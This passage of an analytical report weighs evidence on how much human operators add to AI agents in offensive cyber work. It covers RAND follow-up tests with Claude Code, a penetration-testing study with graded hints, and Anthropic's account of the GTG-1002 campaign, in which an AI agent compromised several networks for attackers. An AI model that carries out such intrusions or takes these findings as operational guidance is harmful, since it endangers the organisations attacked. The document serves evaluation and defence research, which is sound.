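RAND later gave the same challenges to newer AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's software for letting its models work directly on a computer, with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only to work around hung processes.

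A few months earlier, people with chatbots had almost always failed to complete the harder chains in eight hours. Anyone who had completed one with the chatbots of 2025 would have seemed to raise the ceiling, but the same person would have little or nothing to add to Claude Code. The follow-up describes capabilities as of April 2026, so the ceiling found in the original trial was already out of date when RAND published the trial on 28 May.

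The models in the later study were newer and could run commands themselves instead of advising a person who typed them, and RAND's results don't separate the effects of these two changes. Tang and colleagues concluded that people were often the bottleneck in their competition because of poor prompts and missing context. If the same was true in RAND's trial, the people caused part of the 2025 ceiling. Running the 2025 models inside agent software on the same challenges would show how much. If they also solved the harder chains, the people in the trial had been holding them back, and if they failed, the newer models made the difference.

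The follow-up is strictly a team arm, although a script could probably have handled the hung processes. RAND's summary doesn't give the number of runs per challenge. A single success per challenge would be weak evidence of a high success rate, since one success in one attempt is compatible with a true rate as low as 5%. But success on every challenge at this price makes generally low rates unlikely, and an attacker could afford many attempts.

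In one run, Sperisen and colleagues saw a model use the progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. Attackers can gain from this too, since an organisation that has only partly cleaned up after one intrusion may be easier to break into again. In an evaluation, however, it means the target wasn't properly reset, so the second model's success shouldn't count towards its agent-alone rate on that target.

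Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes a similar change in the company's private tests, where some challenges that models could not solve under its test conditions are now within reach. Other accounts from 2026 are more cautious. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026 as finding that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. The failures it lists include losing track of an operation's state and not recovering from simple errors without human help. An operator who fixes those problems mostly raises reliability. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy have since made the report's claim outdated, at least for simulated networks.

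Sperisen and colleagues conclude that evaluators need targets with active defenders, because challenges with passive defenders may soon be so easy that evaluators can't use them to tell systems apart. An operator's value might be quite different against such targets, because failed attempts would have consequences.

### Telling the agent where to look

None of these studies directly tests whether an operator's knowledge can make up for something the agent lacks. The closest evidence comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, in which ten professionals and several agents looked for weaknesses in a university's live network of about 8,000 computers. Two versions of the researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, each ran once for 16 hours, and the researchers scored the first ten hours. The stronger version reported nine valid weaknesses and came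 second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The weaker version, which used GPT-5, reported 11 weaknesses, six of them valid.

This comparison has an agent-alone arm and an operator-alone arm, but no arm that pairs them. A researcher watched each agent run and could stop it, but did not steer it. The targets are also a problem, because an open-ended search of a large network has no fixed list of targets to attempt repeatedly, and most of the weaknesses the professionals found were each found by only one or two of them.

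The researchers then picked four weaknesses that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version hints about each. They tested five levels of help, from only the machine's name to detailed hints, with one run of up to two hours at each level.

| Location of the weakness | Machine name only | General information | Low hints | Medium hints | High hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
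| Mail server | Missed | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
| Login page of a web application | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Web page for editing staff records | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed | Found |
| Remote-control console | Found | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Total found | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

(The paper's text disagrees with its table about the console, and has the agent finding it only with medium and high hints.)

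The agent found each of the four weaknesses at least once, and the researchers conclude that its difficulty lay in spotting the weaknesses, not in exploiting them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The agent succeeded in 8 of the 20 runs, and if every run had a 40% chance regardless of hints, it would still have found all four at least once 72% of the time. The trend across hint levels is better evidence. The agent succeeded in 7 of 12 runs with low, medium or high hints, and in 1 of 8 with less help. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to hints about 5% of the time, and I would discount this a little further because the runs were grouped after the results were in.

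Some failures had other causes. In the high-hint run on the console, the agent ran out of time without submitting anything. In the runs with little help, the agent often reported other, less serious problems on the same machine and moved on. An operator with no special knowledge of the target could correct this by telling the agent to keep going.

The hints came from people who already knew the answers, as in Liu and colleagues' tests. But here ten professionals had also looked for the weaknesses, so we know how hard each was to find. Eight of them found the console. Only two found any of the other three weaknesses, and one of those two found all three. A typical professional could therefore have pointed the agent to the console but probably to none of the others.

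The study does not show whether those hints would count as ceiling-raising. The GPT-5 version had missed the four weaknesses in a single long run, and one failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%. The agent also found the console once when given only the machine's name, so it did not need an explanation of the problem on that target at least. Several more runs per weakness at the lowest level of help would settle the question at modest cost.

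The agent and the professionals had different weaknesses. The agent struggled with graphical interfaces, which is probably why it missed a console that most professionals found. But it also broke into an older server that none of the professionals exploited, because their browsers would not load the server's pages and the agent worked from the command line. A professional working with the agent might have found both, but the trial did not test such teams.

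Tang and colleagues' logs contain similar evidence about what operators know. The person who wrote the competition's challenges reviewed logs for three challenges that several of the autonomous agents had failed. When participants pasted in the challenge text and added nothing, their AI assistant did no better than the agents working alone. On the hardest of the three, a strong team that added pointed questions and observations solved the entire first part, getting further than any autonomous agent, while a weaker team made no progress. These are only a handful of logs, and solving part of a challenge isn't the same as compromising a system, but the results fit the idea that operators matter most when they supply information the agent hasn't found.

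Skill in using AI seems to matter separately from skill in hacking. Participants who reported more experience with AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was clear from the logs, and those who reported little succeeded in 27%. Participants chose their own tasks, so part of the gap could reflect what they attempted. A trial that recruits people only by their security qualifications could still end up with some very weak operators.

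### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected attackers using its model Claude in the GTG-1002 campaign. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) summarises the company's report, in which Anthropic described the campaign as the first known use of a language model for a fully automated, long-running attack with limited human intervention. The agent directed openly available penetration-testing tools almost independently and compromised several networks at once, despite errors in its reasoning.

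The operators' contribution depends on which decisions they kept for themselves. If they only approved the agent's steps, their gain was zero. If they rejected bad steps or caught the agent's reasoning errors, they raised its success rate, and on some networks they may have turned failure into success. If they chose which organisations to attack, they greatly affected the harm but not p or q, because both rates describe an attempt on a target already chosen. "Limited intervention" could describe any of these cases, and an operator who steps in for five minutes to change the plan can matter more than one who approves commands all day.

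Even a complete log of the operators' decisions wouldn't show how much the operators helped, because nobody ran the same agent against the same networks without them. Nobody can run that comparison now, because an organisation that discovers an intrusion changes its systems, and the attackers can't undo being noticed. Attackers also get at most a few attempts at each network, too few to estimate a success rate.

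The evidence is also subject to selection bias. Anthropic investigated this campaign because it detected it, so attackers who failed early or succeeded without attracting attention don't appear in the record. If operators mainly help an agent avoid detection, the campaigns Anthropic catches would tend to be the ones with the least useful operators, and a collection of such cases would understate operators' importance.

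The closest substitute is to rebuild similar networks in a cyber range and run the agent there in three ways: with automatic approval, with a person who can only approve or reject steps, and with a person who can do anything. An evaluator could then see which kind of decision changes the results. The test would still not cover the operators' choice of victims or how they would have reacted to a real security team.

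### What each study can identify

| Study | Arms | Attempts per target | Result | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Agent alone; the same agent with its developers, on its five failures only | Three alone; size of the team sessions not stated | 12 of 17 alone, two more with help | A possible ceiling gain on two targets; no reliability gain or loss |
| Aguirre and colleagues | People alone; people with chatbots | Up to eight hours per person | +18 points for novices and +5 for technical participants on the easiest chain | What AI adds to people |
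| Sperisen and colleagues | Agent with a person handling hung processes | No number in RAND's summary | Every challenge solved in under an hour | That these targets no longer need a skilled operator |
| Hack The Box | Human-only teams; teams with agents | 72 hours per team for 36 challenges | 46% and 73% solved at least one | What AI adds to teams, mixed with who chose to use it |
| *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* | Professionals alone; agents alone; one agent with hints | One run per agent version; one per hint level | Agent second overall; 8 of 20 hinted runs succeeded | Whether the agent can exploit a weakness once someone points to it |
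| Dotterrer and colleagues, on GTG-1002 | Agent with operators | One real campaign | Several networks compromised | That such a team can succeed; neither kind of operator gain |
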